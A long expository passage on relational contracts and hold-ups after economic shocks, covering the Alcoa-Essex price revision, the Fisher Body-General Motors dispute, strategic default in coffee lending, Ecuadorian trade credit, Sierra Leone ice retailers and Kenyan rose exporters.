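Essex had a strong case for keeping the formula. Alcoa had drafted it, knew its own costs best, and could have asked for a floor as Essex had asked for a ceiling. Alcoa was still about $9 million ahead on the contract at trial.

Teitelbaum nevertheless ruled for Alcoa on three legal grounds. Both companies had been mistaken about a basic fact, whether the index could track Alcoa's costs. The rise in costs had made performance impracticable, which in law means possible but extremely burdensome, and had frustrated Alcoa's main purpose, which was to make money. He accepted that Alcoa had taken a risk, but only a limited one, because both companies would have thought a profit below 1 cent or above 7 cents a pound very unlikely. He thought the missing floor showed that they had considered such a loss too remote to bargain over.

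The judge changed the price rather than cancel the contract, because cancelling it would have given Alcoa a windfall in a strong aluminium market and left Essex without its supply. Essex would pay the higher of the fee under the old formula and a fee that gave Alcoa a profit of 1 cent a pound, but never more than the original 65% ceiling. This put Alcoa back at the bottom of the range the companies had expected, or as near to it as the ceiling allowed. At 1980 costs the ceiling applied, so Alcoa would keep losing money, though less than before.

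The appeals court never ruled on the new price. Halpern (1987), in *Application of the Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability*, reports that the court urged the companies to settle, and they did so shortly before the hearing. Stewart Macaulay, who had studied the purchasing agents and their unread forms, described the ruling and the pending appeal as "coercive mediation" because they changed each side's bargaining power and the companies then worked out their own solution. Later courts distinguished the ruling from their own cases or ignored it. The legal scholar John Dawson called it "a lonely monument on a bleak landscape". White and Peters still described it as notorious in *A Footnote for Jack Dawson*, their review of two decades of American cases.

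### Should courts revise contracts?

Teitelbaum argued that long contracts would become too dangerous if the law offered no remedy when a carefully drafted one went badly wrong. Businesses would avoid them or spend heavily on more detailed drafting. He conceded that managers run companies better than judges do, but a judge knows in hindsight what the managers could not have known when they signed. He also thought the prospect of revision would encourage companies to settle, since a party that is sure of winning in court has little reason to negotiate.

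Klein's numbers illustrate how this last argument could work. If Essex sees an even chance that a judge will take away whatever it gains by insisting on the written price, then when the market price is $6 above the contract price, it can expect to gain only $3 million, less than the $5 million of capital it would lose. The possibility of revision therefore doubles the price gap at which Essex would attempt a hold-up, from $5 to $10.

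The main objection is that companies sign contracts to be sure of their obligations. Halpern quotes another critic's warning that long-term contracts would become much less secure if other courts followed Teitelbaum, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones a judge might alter. A party losing money might also sue when it would otherwise have performed or renegotiated. And a judge can mistake a deliberate gamble for an oversight. In 1972 the chemical company Union Carbide agreed to sell ethanol at a price that rose with its costs up to a ceiling. By mid-1974 ethanol cost it 37.2 cents a gallon to make, and the ceiling was 26.5 cents. The court refused relief because it thought the parties had deliberately used the ceiling to put that risk on the seller. Teitelbaum distinguished the case partly because Union Carbide had signed after OPEC's 1971 price increase, when it could have foreseen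 more.

Halpern thinks the ruling has lacked influence because it depends on a view of contracts that most courts do not share. Courts traditionally either enforce a contract or excuse a party from it. Dividing an unexpected loss makes more sense if a long contract is closer to a partnership, in which a side that benefits by chance has a duty to adjust the terms. Lawyers have never agreed that such a duty exists.

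Even Teitelbaum wanted to revise contracts only in a narrow set of cases. He required severe out-of-pocket losses, and would normally have given nothing to a seller who had only missed a better price elsewhere. He treated the much larger profits Alcoa had missed in the open market as immaterial. His rule would therefore help a party whose costs had made cooperation ruinous, but not one tempted to leave because its outside option had improved.

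## Fisher Body and General Motors: a supply contract under a surge in demand

In 1919 General Motors (GM) made a ten-year agreement to buy its closed car bodies (those with a fixed roof and windows) from Fisher Body, the largest body builder in the industry. Only about one new car in ten was closed at the time. In 1926 GM took over the whole company. Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that it did so because Fisher had exploited the contract at GM's expense. The case became economists' standard example of a hold-up, and Klein's 1996 article used it to show how a surge in demand can push a relationship outside the self-enforcing range. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article began the economic theory of the firm, was still arguing in his nineties that the hold-up never happened.

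### What each term guarded against

Once Fisher had built the new plants it needed to supply GM, GM could have threatened to buy elsewhere unless Fisher cut its prices. GM's promise to buy only from Fisher removed that threat, but it also gave Fisher a ten-year monopoly, so the contract had to control the price. GM would pay Fisher's variable costs, such as labour, materials and transport, plus 17.6%. Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, interprets the 17.6% as an allowance for capital and overheads, which Fisher could not easily divide between GM and the other car makers it supplied.

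Brooks, in *The holdup game*, quotes further contract terms that protected GM. Fisher had to use "the most modern, efficient and economical methods". It could not charge GM more than it charged others for similar bodies, and arbitrators would settle disputes about costs. GM could buy elsewhere if Fisher's prices rose well above the market or if Fisher could not deliver what GM ordered. The contract did not say where Fisher should build its plants or who should pay for them.

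### Klein's account of the shock

GM's output grew by half between 1919 and 1924, then by 42% in 1925 and another 48% in 1926. Buyers were also switching to closed cars, which rose from 24% of the industry's sales in 1923 to 72% in 1926. Klein estimates that Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled in two years. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, puts closed bodies at about 45% of GM's sales in 1924. Klein had earlier dated the surge to that year and put the share at about two-thirds, but he later acknowledged that this figure was GM's forecast for 1925.

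In Klein's original account, Fisher exploited the formula by using too much labour and too little machinery, because it could bill GM for wages plus 17.6% but could not bill it for machines. Fisher also put its plants far from GM's, because it could add the same markup to the cost of moving the bodies.

Suppose a machine costing $100,000 a year would replace labour costing $150,000. Buying it would save the two companies $50,000. But if Fisher hires the labour, it bills GM $176,400 and makes $26,400. If it buys the machine, it bills nothing extra and loses $100,000. GM would therefore have to pay Fisher at least $126,400 a year to install the machine, and would gain by paying any amount below $176,400.

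Fisher could have done this from the start. Klein argues that it held back because it had more to lose if GM refused to renew the contract than it could gain in the meantime, and that the surge reversed this. He concedes that lasting growth in GM's orders would also have made renewal more valuable. His tentative explanation is that closed bodies had become critical to GM just as it was trying to dominate a growing market, so Fisher could now threaten the profits of the whole company.

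Fisher was harder to deter from cheating because the contract locked GM in until 1929. Suppose Fisher's discount factor is 0.9 a year. If GM could leave after one year of cheating, Fisher would stay honest as long as its yearly gain from cheating was less than nine times the yearly profit it would later lose. With four years left on the contract, the limit falls to 1.9 times that profit, and with ten years left, to about half of that profit. By this calculation, Fisher was hardest to deter at the start of the contract, so the lock-in alone cannot explain why trouble began in 1925.

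### Rare but very large hold-ups

Klein's 1996 article uses two probability diagrams to illustrate how written terms in general change the risk of a hold-up. Without written terms, there is a fair chance that one party could gain a moderate amount from a hold-up. Written terms make it more likely that neither party could gain much, but also more likely that one could gain a very large amount, because a court will enforce the terms even in conditions that nobody foresaw when writing them.

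Suppose a company has $5 million of private enforcement capital. Without written terms, it has a 30% chance of being able to take $8 million from its partner. With them, it has a 5% chance of being able to take $40 million. The terms reduce the partner's expected loss from a hold-up from $2.4 million to $2 million, so the partner may be right to sign, even though a $40 million loss could ruin it.

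Klein uses franchises to show how written terms can shift private enforcement capital to the party more likely to be tempted. A franchise operator can save money by lowering quality, while much of the damage falls on the brand and the other outlets. An exclusive territory, for example, raises the operator's yearly earnings, so the operator has more to lose if the company ends the franchise.

Suppose the operator has $3 million of this capital and could gain $5 million by cheating, while the company has $9 million and could gain $4 million. Terms that move $3 million to the operator leave each with $6 million, so neither cheats. If the terms moved more than $5 million, the company would be tempted to cheat. The exclusive territory works like a side payment, except that the parties agree on it before any shock.

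### Plants and production methods

The claim that Fisher put its body plants far from GM's factories turned out to be wrong. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, reports that nearly all the body plants Fisher added between 1921 and 1925 were near a GM factory. Brooks gathered the evidence as Coase's research assistant, so he is not a neutral reviewer of the dispute. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber, in *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), also used floor space and other records to work out which of Fisher's plants made bodies.

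Klein replied that Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber had missed nine of 16 plants, but his own list supports their conclusion. Twelve of the 14 assembly plants that Fisher built or bought from 1919 to 1924 were near a GM factory. By 2007 Klein accepted that Fisher had not put any of its plants in the wrong place.

There is no good evidence that Fisher used too much labour either. Coase points out that wasteful methods would have hurt Fisher's business with other car makers, and that GM chose three of the five members of Fisher's finance committee. In 2007 Klein acknowledged that the contract had a term to prevent such methods. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein also accepts that GM itself bought and owned the tools and dies that fitted only its cars. In the original account, these were among the investments that exposed Fisher to a hold-up.

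The formula may have become too generous without any misconduct. Alfred Sloan, GM's president at the time of the merger, testified in an antitrust case in the 1950s that the contract had become "burdensome", partly because higher volume had made Fisher's prices uncompetitive. If Fisher has $100 of variable costs and $100 of capital, the markup earns it 17.6% on its capital, ignoring overheads. If sales and variable costs double but capital only has to rise to $140, it earns 25%. As with Alcoa, the formula no longer produced the result the parties had intended, though here the seller gained.

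### The dispute over Flint

The companies did quarrel over where to put one plant. In 1925 GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies beside the Buick factory in Flint, Michigan, instead of shipping them 57 miles from Detroit. The Fishers preferred to expand in Detroit. Once GM owned all of Fisher, it bought a plant in Flint, began making bodies there in November 1926 and closed the Detroit plant the next year. The Flint plant became the largest car-body plant in the world.

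Klein's 2000 article treats this dispute as the hold-up. By staying in Detroit, Fisher avoided paying for a new plant and charged GM for the extra transport, plus the markup. Coase and Freeland see ordinary commercial reasons for staying. Fisher's largest plant was in Detroit and also supplied Chrysler. A plant in Flint would have depended on GM, which had promised to buy from Fisher for only four more years.

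Klein agrees that Fisher needed at least a longer contract before it built in Flint. He calls Fisher's behaviour a hold-up because the company used GM's remaining years of exclusivity to bargain for more. It is hard to tell from the surviving letters and testimony whether Fisher wanted more than a fair return on the new plant. Roider (2006), in *Fisher Body revisited*, supports Klein with a formal model in which growing demand for closed bodies was pivotal. The model shows that Klein's explanation is coherent, but it cannot establish what the Fishers intended.

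### A hold-up in 1922?

Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, gave a different account of how Fisher carried out the hold-up. In 1922 GM asked for smaller body plants next to its Chevrolet factories. Fisher was reluctant, and GM agreed to pay for half of the new plants. Fisher then earned the same markup while putting up less capital. On this account there were no badly located plants because the companies settled before Fisher built any.

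GM did help pay for the plants, but Klein had interpreted this differently in his 2000 article, which listed three plants that GM financed between 1922 and 1924 among the investments Fisher made while the contract was working well. Brooks also objects that it is unclear why Fisher should have owed GM the full cost, since Klein says that nobody in 1919 foresaw the request for smaller plants, and the contract did not say who would pay for them.

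Minutes from July 1922 show that Fred Fisher, the eldest brother, suggested building the plants on Chevrolet's land and leasing them to Fisher Body. Those at the meeting agreed that GM should own them. Partners who want to keep a relationship going often share the cost of an unexpected change this way. This arrangement was a hold-up only if Fisher Body had already agreed to bear the whole cost.

GM may also have been less trapped than Klein suggests, because it could order bodies elsewhere if Fisher could not meet its requirements. The legal scholar Victor Goldberg went further and argued that the contract was not legally enforceable. In *GM-Fisher*, Klein (2008) replies that this would not matter, since both companies believed the contract was binding and acted on that belief.

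### What GM's 60% stake could and could not do

GM owned most of Fisher throughout the dispute. In 1919 it bought 300,000 newly issued shares at $92 each, which gave it 60% of the company for $27.6 million. Freeland argues that GM mainly wanted to secure the Fisher brothers' skills. Ford had just placed its largest order with Fisher, and financiers in Cleveland were negotiating with the brothers to set up another body company.

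The brothers wanted to stay independent, so GM gave up much of the control that a majority stake normally brings. A trust held GM's shares in Fisher until October 1924 and could vote them only if all four trustees, including Fred Fisher, agreed. GM chose seven of Fisher's 14 directors and two of the seven members of the committee that ran Fisher's operations.

Freeland argues that after October 1924 GM could have stopped any hold-up by voting its shares. Klein answers that GM still chose only half the board, and that the other shareholders might have sued if GM had cancelled a contract that benefited them. Sloan testified that GM "always had to respect the forty percent outstanding interests".

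Freeland also cites Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury, who wrote in a history that the companies dropped the cost-plus formula in 1924. But Klein found that the documents they relied on concerned only the brothers' employment. In May 1926 Fisher's directors told shareholders that the 1919 contract was still running and had been "exceedingly profitable". The directors did not specifically mention the formula, so their statement is strong evidence that the contract was still in force but weaker evidence that the formula still set the price.

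The stake did reduce GM's losses, since GM's share of the profit from each dollar Fisher overcharged it was 60 cents. But this did little to restrain the brothers, who owned about 20% of Fisher and, after 1924, only about 1.6% of GM through a share plan. Each dollar of overcharging gained them about 20 cents through Fisher and cost them less than one cent through GM. They would have needed to own half of GM to gain nothing from overcharging it.

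The Fisher brothers had much less reason to waste money. A dollar of needless transport would have gained them about 3.5 cents through the markup and cost them 1.7 cents through their GM shares. The share plan that Freeland emphasises therefore made waste less attractive, but it hardly discouraged the brothers from seeking a higher price or getting GM to pay for a plant.

GM's shares in Fisher served as a hostage that discouraged GM from harming Fisher, but they gave the brothers no reason to treat GM well. Part-ownership could have protected GM only if GM had enough control to overrule the brothers or if the brothers had a much larger stake in GM's success.

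### Full merger as a remedy

Sloan testified that buying the remaining 40% of Fisher Body was "a must", and GM had several reasons for wanting it. Coase stresses that GM hoped to draw the Fisher brothers further into its management and feared that the remaining shares might pass to someone difficult to deal with. Freeland agrees about the shares and adds that GM wanted to settle how to pay for new plants and where to put them, to design bodies and chassis together now that it was changing its models every year, and to keep Fisher's skills and capacity from competitors such as Chrysler.

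Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber likewise emphasised coordination. Klein replies that companies can coordinate without merging if they trust each other enough, as Japanese car makers and their suppliers often do under loosely written contracts. GM and Fisher had relied on rigid terms because neither had enough to lose from breaking an informal understanding. The merger removed the need for those terms because GM could decide where to build. But the brothers would have less financial reason to run Fisher well once they no longer owned part of it.

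The price GM paid is difficult to reconcile with Klein's changing account. According to Freeland, GM exchanged $136 million of its own shares for Fisher Body shares with a market value of $92 million. In 2000, Klein described the purchase as the side payment Fisher had been demanding. He later wrote that the terms of the purchase gave Fisher no continuing return from the hold-up. Fred Fisher thought GM had undervalued Fisher Body.

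The merger did not end the brothers' bargaining power either, because full ownership gave GM control of Fisher's plants but could not make the brothers stay. In 1934 they threatened to leave together, and GM gave them options on 100,000 of its shares. One GM executive called this "almost a 'hold up'", and Freeland argues that it was a real one. Klein values the options at only about $1.1 million and thinks they may simply have restored the brothers' stake in GM's success, since the Depression had forced them to sell their shares.

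### If the critics are right

If Coase and Freeland are right, Fisher Body and General Motors had a business dispute that ended in a merger, and the case is not good evidence that a surge in demand caused a hold-up. Either way, the contract, the 60% stake and the quarrel over Flint are well documented. Klein's argument about written terms does not depend on what the Fishers did. The Alcoa contract is a better documented example of a formula that failed when conditions changed.

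Coase offered A. O. Smith as a counterexample to the idea that such problems lead companies to merge. A. O. Smith was a Milwaukee company that made car frames mainly for GM, and much of its equipment was suited only to GM's cars. The two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. Klein considers such cases compatible with his theory, and cites research showing that companies are more likely to merge with a supplier, or make a part themselves, when the necessary investments are worth little outside the relationship.

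## Coffee mills: defaults when the world price jumps

The coffee trade offers better evidence than the Fisher Body dispute, which depends on what a few people intended a century ago. Coffee has hundreds of similar contracts and a public world price. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (2019), Blouin and Macchiavello used the trade to test directly whether a change in market conditions pushes business relationships outside their self-enforcing range. They looked for strategic default, in which a party deliberately breaks a promise it could keep.

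The sellers are coffee-washing mills, which buy ripe cherries from farmers and process them for export. Cherries make up 60–70% of a mill's costs, and the mill has to pay for them during a harvest that lasts four or five months. Before the harvest, the mill signs contracts to deliver coffee to foreign buyers later. A lender then advances it 40–70% of the value of those contracts. The mill spends the loan on cherries and ships the processed coffee, and the buyer repays the lender directly.

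One international lender shared its records of all 967 loans it had made over 12 years, to 272 mills in 24 countries. Most went to Peru, Mexico, Nicaragua, Rwanda and Guatemala, and the average loan was $473,000. The contracts were formal, but everyone the researchers interviewed thought it was nearly impossible to enforce them in court or through arbitration. The main deterrent to default is the prospect of losing future orders and loans.

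### Fixed and market-linked prices

About 45% of the contracts fix the price of the coffee at signing. The rest pay the New York market price at delivery, plus or minus a set amount. A mill with a fixed price keeps its promise if

(market price − contract price) × quantity ≤ relationship value

The left side is the temptation to default, and the right side is the value of the mill's future business with the buyer and the lender. Suppose a mill has promised coffee for $500,000 and would lose future business worth $200,000 by defaulting. It delivers unless the market price rises more than 40% above the contract price. If the contract price is linked to the market, a rise gives the mill no reason to default, because the original buyer pays about as much as anyone else would.

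This temptation arises when the price is higher than the parties expected, because they would have agreed on a high contract price if they had expected a high market price. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore compared the market price at delivery with the futures price for that date at the time of signing. If coffee for December delivery trades at $1.50 a pound in May and sells for $1.80 in December, the price surprise for a December contract signed in May is 20%. Two contracts due on the same day can have different surprises if the parties signed them at different times.

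An unexpected price rise of 10% increased the default rate on fixed-price contracts by about three percentage points, from an average of about 13%. The effect on market-linked contracts was close to zero. The result for fixed-price contracts was similar when the researchers compared only loans signed in the same month, and when they allowed for seasonal patterns in each country.

Much of the evidence comes from large surprises, where the price ended up 50–80% higher than expected. The result holds when the largest tenth of surprises is excluded, but it is no longer statistically significant when the largest quarter is excluded. We would expect this if mills have a self-enforcing range, because a small surprise leaves most of them inside it.

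### Ruling out mills that could not deliver

A mill with a fixed-price contract might also default because it cannot afford to deliver. If the world price rises during the harvest, farmers want more for their cherries, but the price the mill receives stays the same. A mill with a market-linked price would not have this problem, so comparing the two kinds of contract cannot show whether a mill defaulted because it could not afford to deliver or because it wanted more money.

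The timing of the coffee season provides a better test. By the end of the harvest, mills have made more than 90% of their payments to farmers but only about half of their deliveries. A price rise after that point cannot increase the cost of the coffee they have already bought. Blouin and Macchiavello identified post-harvest weeks in which the price jumped by at least 3%, and compared contracts due shortly before each jump with contracts due shortly after it.

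| Type of price | Time on each side of the jump | Number of contracts | Change in default rate after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 week | 70 | +12 points |
| Fixed | 2 weeks | 123 | +14 points |
| Fixed | 3 weeks | 154 | +11 points |
| Market-linked | 2 weeks | 150 | −0.5 points |

The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain. If half of the 70 contracts in the one-week comparison fell due after a jump, a difference of 12 points amounts to about four defaults. The effect is also surprisingly large, since the earlier estimate implies that a 3% price rise should increase the default rate by only about one point. Some jumps were bigger than 3%, and some mills may already have been close to their limit, but these factors may not explain such a large difference.

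Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that 42–59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were deliberate. The lower figure comes from the price rises after the harvest. For the upper figure, they take the difference between the default rate when the price turned out higher than expected (14.5%) and the rate otherwise (6.8%), and divide it by the overall default rate of 13%. But that 7.7-point difference applies only to contracts where the price was higher than expected. Across all fixed-price contracts, defaults above the 6.8% baseline come to 6.2 points, or 48% of the total, so a little under half seems a better estimate.

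### Inferring a default from the loan

The lender's records show who repaid each loan and when, but not whether the coffee reached the original buyer. In the main measure, a loan is in default if the lender wrote it off, restructured it, or had not received full repayment 90 days after the due date.

The main measure of default is an awkward substitute for a broken sale contract. The original buyer repaid the loan on time in 78% of cases and late in 8%. In 1% nobody repaid it, and in the other 13% the mill or a different buyer repaid it, usually on time. Payment by a different buyer is probably the clearest sign that the mill sold the coffee elsewhere, but the measure leaves it out if it arrived on time. The measure includes late payments by the original buyer, which Blouin and Macchiavello interpret as the mill looking for a better offer and failing to find one, though shipments can be late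 for many other reasons.

The results hold up when the measure is instead repayment by a different buyer, repayment by the mill, or all of these signs together. On the broadest measure, an estimated 36–57% of defaults are deliberate. It is also unlikely that ordinary delays would follow price surprises on fixed-price contracts but not on market-linked ones.

No version of the measure counts deals that the parties saved by changing the price. One buyer said that mills "definitely" tried to renegotiate when prices rose, and that the buyer usually agreed because enforcing the contract was almost impossible and finding other coffee was not always a good choice. Since renegotiation saved some deals, price surprises probably put more of the original agreements outside their self-enforcing range than ended in default. Asking for a higher price still hurts a mill's reputation, because buyers see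 it as a sign of an unreliable supplier.

When prices fall, buyers have a similar reason to refuse coffee at the contract price and buy it more cheaply elsewhere, but Blouin and Macchiavello found no increase in defaults. Buyers usually hedge their purchases on the futures market, and a buyer that refuses a delivery may struggle to meet its futures obligations, which courts enforce. The lender may also be financing the buyer's other suppliers, so a default could endanger those supplies.

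### After a default

Mills that defaulted on fixed-price contracts were about 7.5 percentage points less likely to receive another loan from the lender. Mills that defaulted after a price rise were less likely to get one than mills that defaulted when the price had not risen. For defaults caused by price surprises, the estimated drop was about 53 percentage points, though with a very wide margin of error. The lender may have been punishing these mills or may have learned that they were unreliable, but in either case a mill that defaulted for a better price put its future loans at risk.

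Blouin and Macchiavello also tracked down the mills that had defaulted. Nearly all were still in business years later, though no longer with this lender. Their survival is consistent with the idea that many could have kept their promises, but struggling owners may also have carried on because a mill's equipment is hard to sell or use for anything else. It also suggests that the mills found other trading partners, which would have limited the damage to their reputations.

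Farmers also defaulted in later price surges. Angel (2021), in *Major coffee buyers face losses as Colombia farmers fail to deliver*, reported that Colombian farmers had failed to deliver up to a million bags, nearly 10% of the country's crop, after world prices rose 55%. Industry sources said the farmers were reselling the coffee at the new price. In Brazil, *Exclusive-Major commodities traders sue Brazil coffee farmers for defaults*, by Teixeira and Angel, reported that large traders took legal action against hundreds of farmers, so merchants there at least thought the courts were worth trying. In Vietnam, the price rose by a third between November 2023 and January 2024. Phan, who runs a coffee exporter and is not a neutral source, complained in *Greedy Vietnamese coffee farmers cause supply chain chaos* that farmers had broken fixed-price deals and were holding out for higher prices. None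 of these reports compares fixed prices with market-linked ones, so it is hard to say how many of the farmers could have delivered.

### What indexing costs

Market-linked contracts remove the temptation to default, but parties still sign fixed-price ones because they insure the mill against a fall in the price. Suppose a mill spends $450,000 to produce coffee worth $500,000 at the expected price. If the price falls by 20%, a mill with a market-linked contract receives $400,000 and loses $50,000, while a mill with a fixed price still makes its profit. Foreign buyers can protect themselves against price changes on the futures market, but most mills cannot, so it makes sense for the buyer to bear the risk.

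A buyer and a lender will offer this insurance only if they expect the mill to deliver when prices are high. In Blouin and Macchiavello's model, a mill with very valuable relationships gets a fixed price and as much credit as it needs. If its relationships are somewhat less valuable, it may still get a fixed price, but with less credit. Once their value falls below a certain level, the mill does better with a market-linked price, which gives it less reason to default and so lets it borrow more. It then bears the risk of a price fall and produces less coffee.

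Deliberate defaults occur in the relatively strong relationships because parties in weaker ones have already switched to contracts that give them no temptation to default. Counting defaults alone would therefore miss much of the cost of weak enforcement.

To estimate this cost, the researchers needed to know the value of each relationship, which they could not observe. They inferred it from the terms of 307 loans to mills with detailed financial accounts, finding for each loan the relationship value that best explained its interest rate and type of price. The median was 44% of the value of the sale contract, and the average was 158% because some relationships were worth far more. The calculation did not use data on defaults, but the results broadly agree with the values implied by which mills defaulted.

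These values may be too high. The model assumes that a mill that defaults can also keep the loan, but in practice someone eventually repaid nearly every loan. If mills could never keep the money, a very cautious estimate would subtract the whole loan from the relationship value. Loans are worth 40–70% of the sale contract, so this would leave the median relationship with little or no value. Blouin and Macchiavello argue that their broader conclusions would hold even with a lower estimate.

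They calculate that mills produce on average 15.8% less than they would if contracts were perfectly enforceable. Other plausible assumptions about the mills' attitude to risk and the supply of cherries give losses from 11.5% to 17.6%. About 26% of the mills lose no output, 39% produce less because they lack insurance, and 35% would produce more if they could borrow more at the same interest rate. Mills with market-linked prices produce 18% less on average than they would with perfect enforcement. With fixed prices they would lose more than half their output, because they could borrow so little.

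The coffee formula also avoids the problem with Alcoa's index, which followed general prices while the cost of electricity soared. The formula follows the price that creates the temptation to default, although it cannot perfectly track the price of coffee of a particular origin or quality.

Blouin and Macchiavello were less able to study outside options. They found no reliable link between the value of a mill's relationships and the number of other buyers and lenders available to it, but they could see only the buyers and lenders that dealt with this lender's clients. Their test therefore concerns a higher payoff from cheating once, not a lasting improvement in a mill's alternatives. Evidence from Rwanda is more useful on lasting improvements. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that competition between mills there made informal agreements harder to sustain. Other lenders' clients might also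 behave differently, though Blouin and Macchiavello report similar results from the same test on a sample of Costa Rican mills.

### New and old customers in Ecuador

The value of a relationship depends partly on how long the parties have traded. Brugués (2026), in *Take the Goods and Run*, examined this in Ecuador, where the buyer is the party who can cheat. Manufacturers deliver most goods on credit, and a customer can keep them without paying. Collecting a debt through a civil court in Quito takes about two years.

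Brugués used electronic tax invoices from 2016 and 2017 for 49 manufacturers of textiles, medicines and cement products, and older tax records to see how long each customer had been buying from each manufacturer. Customers who had been buying longer bought more and paid up to 3% less for the same quantity. Only customers who bought on credit received these growing discounts. Those who paid in advance could not default, so the manufacturers did not need to reward them for paying.

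A new customer's only reason to pay for its first order is the profit it expects on later ones. At a monthly discount factor of 0.8, a customer that owes $10,000 will pay only if it expects to earn at least $2,500 a month from future orders. A manufacturer can therefore use backloading, as in the oil contracts, by starting with small orders, which limit the unpaid bill, and promising larger quantities and better prices later.

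Brugués estimated that new relationships produced about 30% of the largest possible joint gain, while those that had lasted five years or more produced over 80%. Almost all new customers were at the edge of the self-enforcing range and would have defaulted if the manufacturer had raised its price without offering them something better later. Blouin and Macchiavello found a similar pattern among coffee mills, where a price surprise had less effect on default if the parties had done more business together.

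In the Ecuadorian study, Brugués inferred the temptation to default from prices, quantities and costs, and assumed that manufacturers always kept their promises about future terms, so the study is not a second test of what happens after a shock. Customers who bought more were also more likely to stay, so some of the difference between old and new relationships may come from which ones lasted.

Brugués also used the model to examine what would happen if courts could make every customer pay. The joint gain would rise at first but later fall below its level under the informal agreements. These manufacturers face little competition, and the risk of default forces them to offer established customers larger quantities and better prices. With perfect enforcement, they could keep supplies low and prices high. In most relationships, the joint gain would increase if Ecuador both enforced payment and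 reduced the manufacturers' power over prices.

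## Sierra Leone ice and Kenyan roses: relationships that survived or were rebuilt

New factories began making ice in 2013, which gave fishing firms near Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, lastingly better alternatives, whereas the jump in the coffee price gave a mill only a one-time gain from defaulting. Ghani and Reed (2022), in *Relationships on the Rocks*, collected 18 months of sales records from the ice trade and saw informal agreements break down and then return on different terms.

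### Priority in exchange for loyalty

Ice lets a boat stay at sea for days and catch larger, more valuable fish. At first a single manufacturer supplied the three main wharves through five independent retailers, who sold to over 150 fishing firms. The manufacturer set the retail price and paid retailers a fixed commission per bag, so the retailers could not compete on price, but they could decide which firms got ice first.

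About 18% of the fishing firms' ice orders arrived late. The factory's machines and trucks kept breaking down, and the manufacturer preferred to serve restaurants and party planners, who paid about twice as much. A firm whose ice was late still had to feed its crew, typically ten people, and might lose the day's fishing. When a truck brought only part of what the firms had ordered, the retailer decided which firms would wait.

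Retailers told Ghani and Reed that 73% of the firms were loyal, meaning that they would wait for the retailer's ice even if they could get some earlier elsewhere. On days when the manufacturer's sales to restaurants and other outside customers were one standard deviation higher, the chance of a late delivery rose by about 6 percentage points for loyal firms and about 9 points for the others. Retailers partly protected loyal firms from shortages in return for steady business.

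### Loyalty lapses

Four more manufacturers then entered the market and more than doubled its capacity. Two financed their entry with savings from selling packaged water, and the other two bought their machines on credit from an importer. The timing of each entry depended on factors such as installation delays, so the new factories were probably not a response to changes in fishing firms' demand.

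Ice became about 8% cheaper. The share of orders that arrived late fell from 21.7% in the first half of 2013 to 1.4% in the first half of 2014. About 5% of the fishing firms had switched retailers during the study before the new factories opened, and about half did afterwards. In Goderich, the only wharf that already had several retailers, 80% switched.

The new factories gave the firms a better outside option and made the retailers' promise of priority almost worthless. Assuming a late delivery costs a firm $100, complete protection against lateness was worth about $22 an order in early 2013 but only $1.40 a year later. Retailers therefore had to offer something other than priority to win back customers.

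### Credit rebuilds it

The retailers in Goderich began to let more firms pay for their ice after the fishing trip, without interest, while informal lenders charged 2–3% a week. Total credit in Goderich more than doubled, and much of the increase went to firms the retailers already considered loyal. Before the new factories opened, these firms had received credit on 15% of their orders. By April–June 2014, that share had risen by 20 percentage points more than expected from the changes among other firms and at the other wharves. Switching began to fall in the same months.

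The retailers already knew which of these firms kept their word. A firm that left might also have trouble getting credit from a retailer who didn't know it. One retailer told Ghani and Reed that credit does not tie a customer to him, but that "not providing credit will make a customer leave you". A firm saved only about $2 in interest on a typical $85 order repaid after a week, so the credit probably mattered most to firms short of cash.

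Other explanations for the extra credit fit less well. The original manufacturer did not lend the retailers more, and the new ones made them pay in advance. Retailers earned more at all three wharves, but credit grew substantially only in Goderich, where a dissatisfied firm could easily switch retailers. This pattern resembles the wage contracts that Thomas and Worrall studied, in which a worker gets a raise only when he would otherwise leave.

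The evidence that relationships recovered is weaker than the evidence that they broke down. The extra credit for loyal firms is clear only in April–June 2014. Averaged over the whole period after the new factories opened, it is too small to distinguish from chance. Ebola reached Freetown in July 2014 and ended the data collection. In interviews over the following year, retailers and fishing firms said credit had gradually declined but was still above its old level, and that firms were switching less.

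Before the new factories opened, the original retailers and the original manufacturer both had a 100% share of ice sales at every wharf. Afterward, the retailers kept a larger share than the manufacturer.

| Wharf | Original manufacturer | Original retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Tombo | 65% | 87% |
| Aberdeen | 58% | 89% |
| Goderich | 92% | 96% |

Three new retailers appeared, but none lasted six months. Ghani and Reed think newcomers struggled because they did not know which customers were reliable. The original retailers could also buy from the new factories, so newcomers had no obvious advantage in supply. The manufacturer had no such protection from new competitors, because its retailers could sell those competitors' ice.

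### What it means to refuse a better price

Kenyan rose exporters faced a different sudden shock, a few weeks of violence that made it hard to deliver. Judging how much they would do to protect a relationship requires knowing what it was worth. *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) estimates this from the better offers that exporters turned down.

Exporters can sell roses at auctions in the Netherlands, where the price changes constantly, or directly to foreign buyers at a price that stays fairly steady through the season. Direct sales save on transport and fees and make planning easier, but courts are little help in a dispute, because a buyer can claim that the roses arrived wilted and refuse to pay, and the exporter cannot prove otherwise.

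Suppose an exporter has promised a buyer 10,000 roses at 10 cents each, and the auction price is 16 cents. The exporter gives up €600 by delivering the roses instead of selling them at the auction, and the buyer gives up €1,000 by paying for them. If both keep their promises, the future of the relationship must be worth at least €600 to the exporter and €1,000 to the buyer. Together these come to €1,600, the auction value of the roses.

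Macchiavello and Morjaria applied this reasoning to customs records. For each relationship, they found the week of the season in which the promised roses would have been worth most at the auction. For about 40% of relationships this was the week of Valentine's Day. On average, the relationship was worth at least 3.8 times its average weekly sales, or about 7% of a year's sales. The minimum was 2.7 weeks' sales for the buyer and 1.6 for the exporter. (These add up to more than 3.8, probably because an exporter whose agreed price was above the auction price counts as having given up nothing.)

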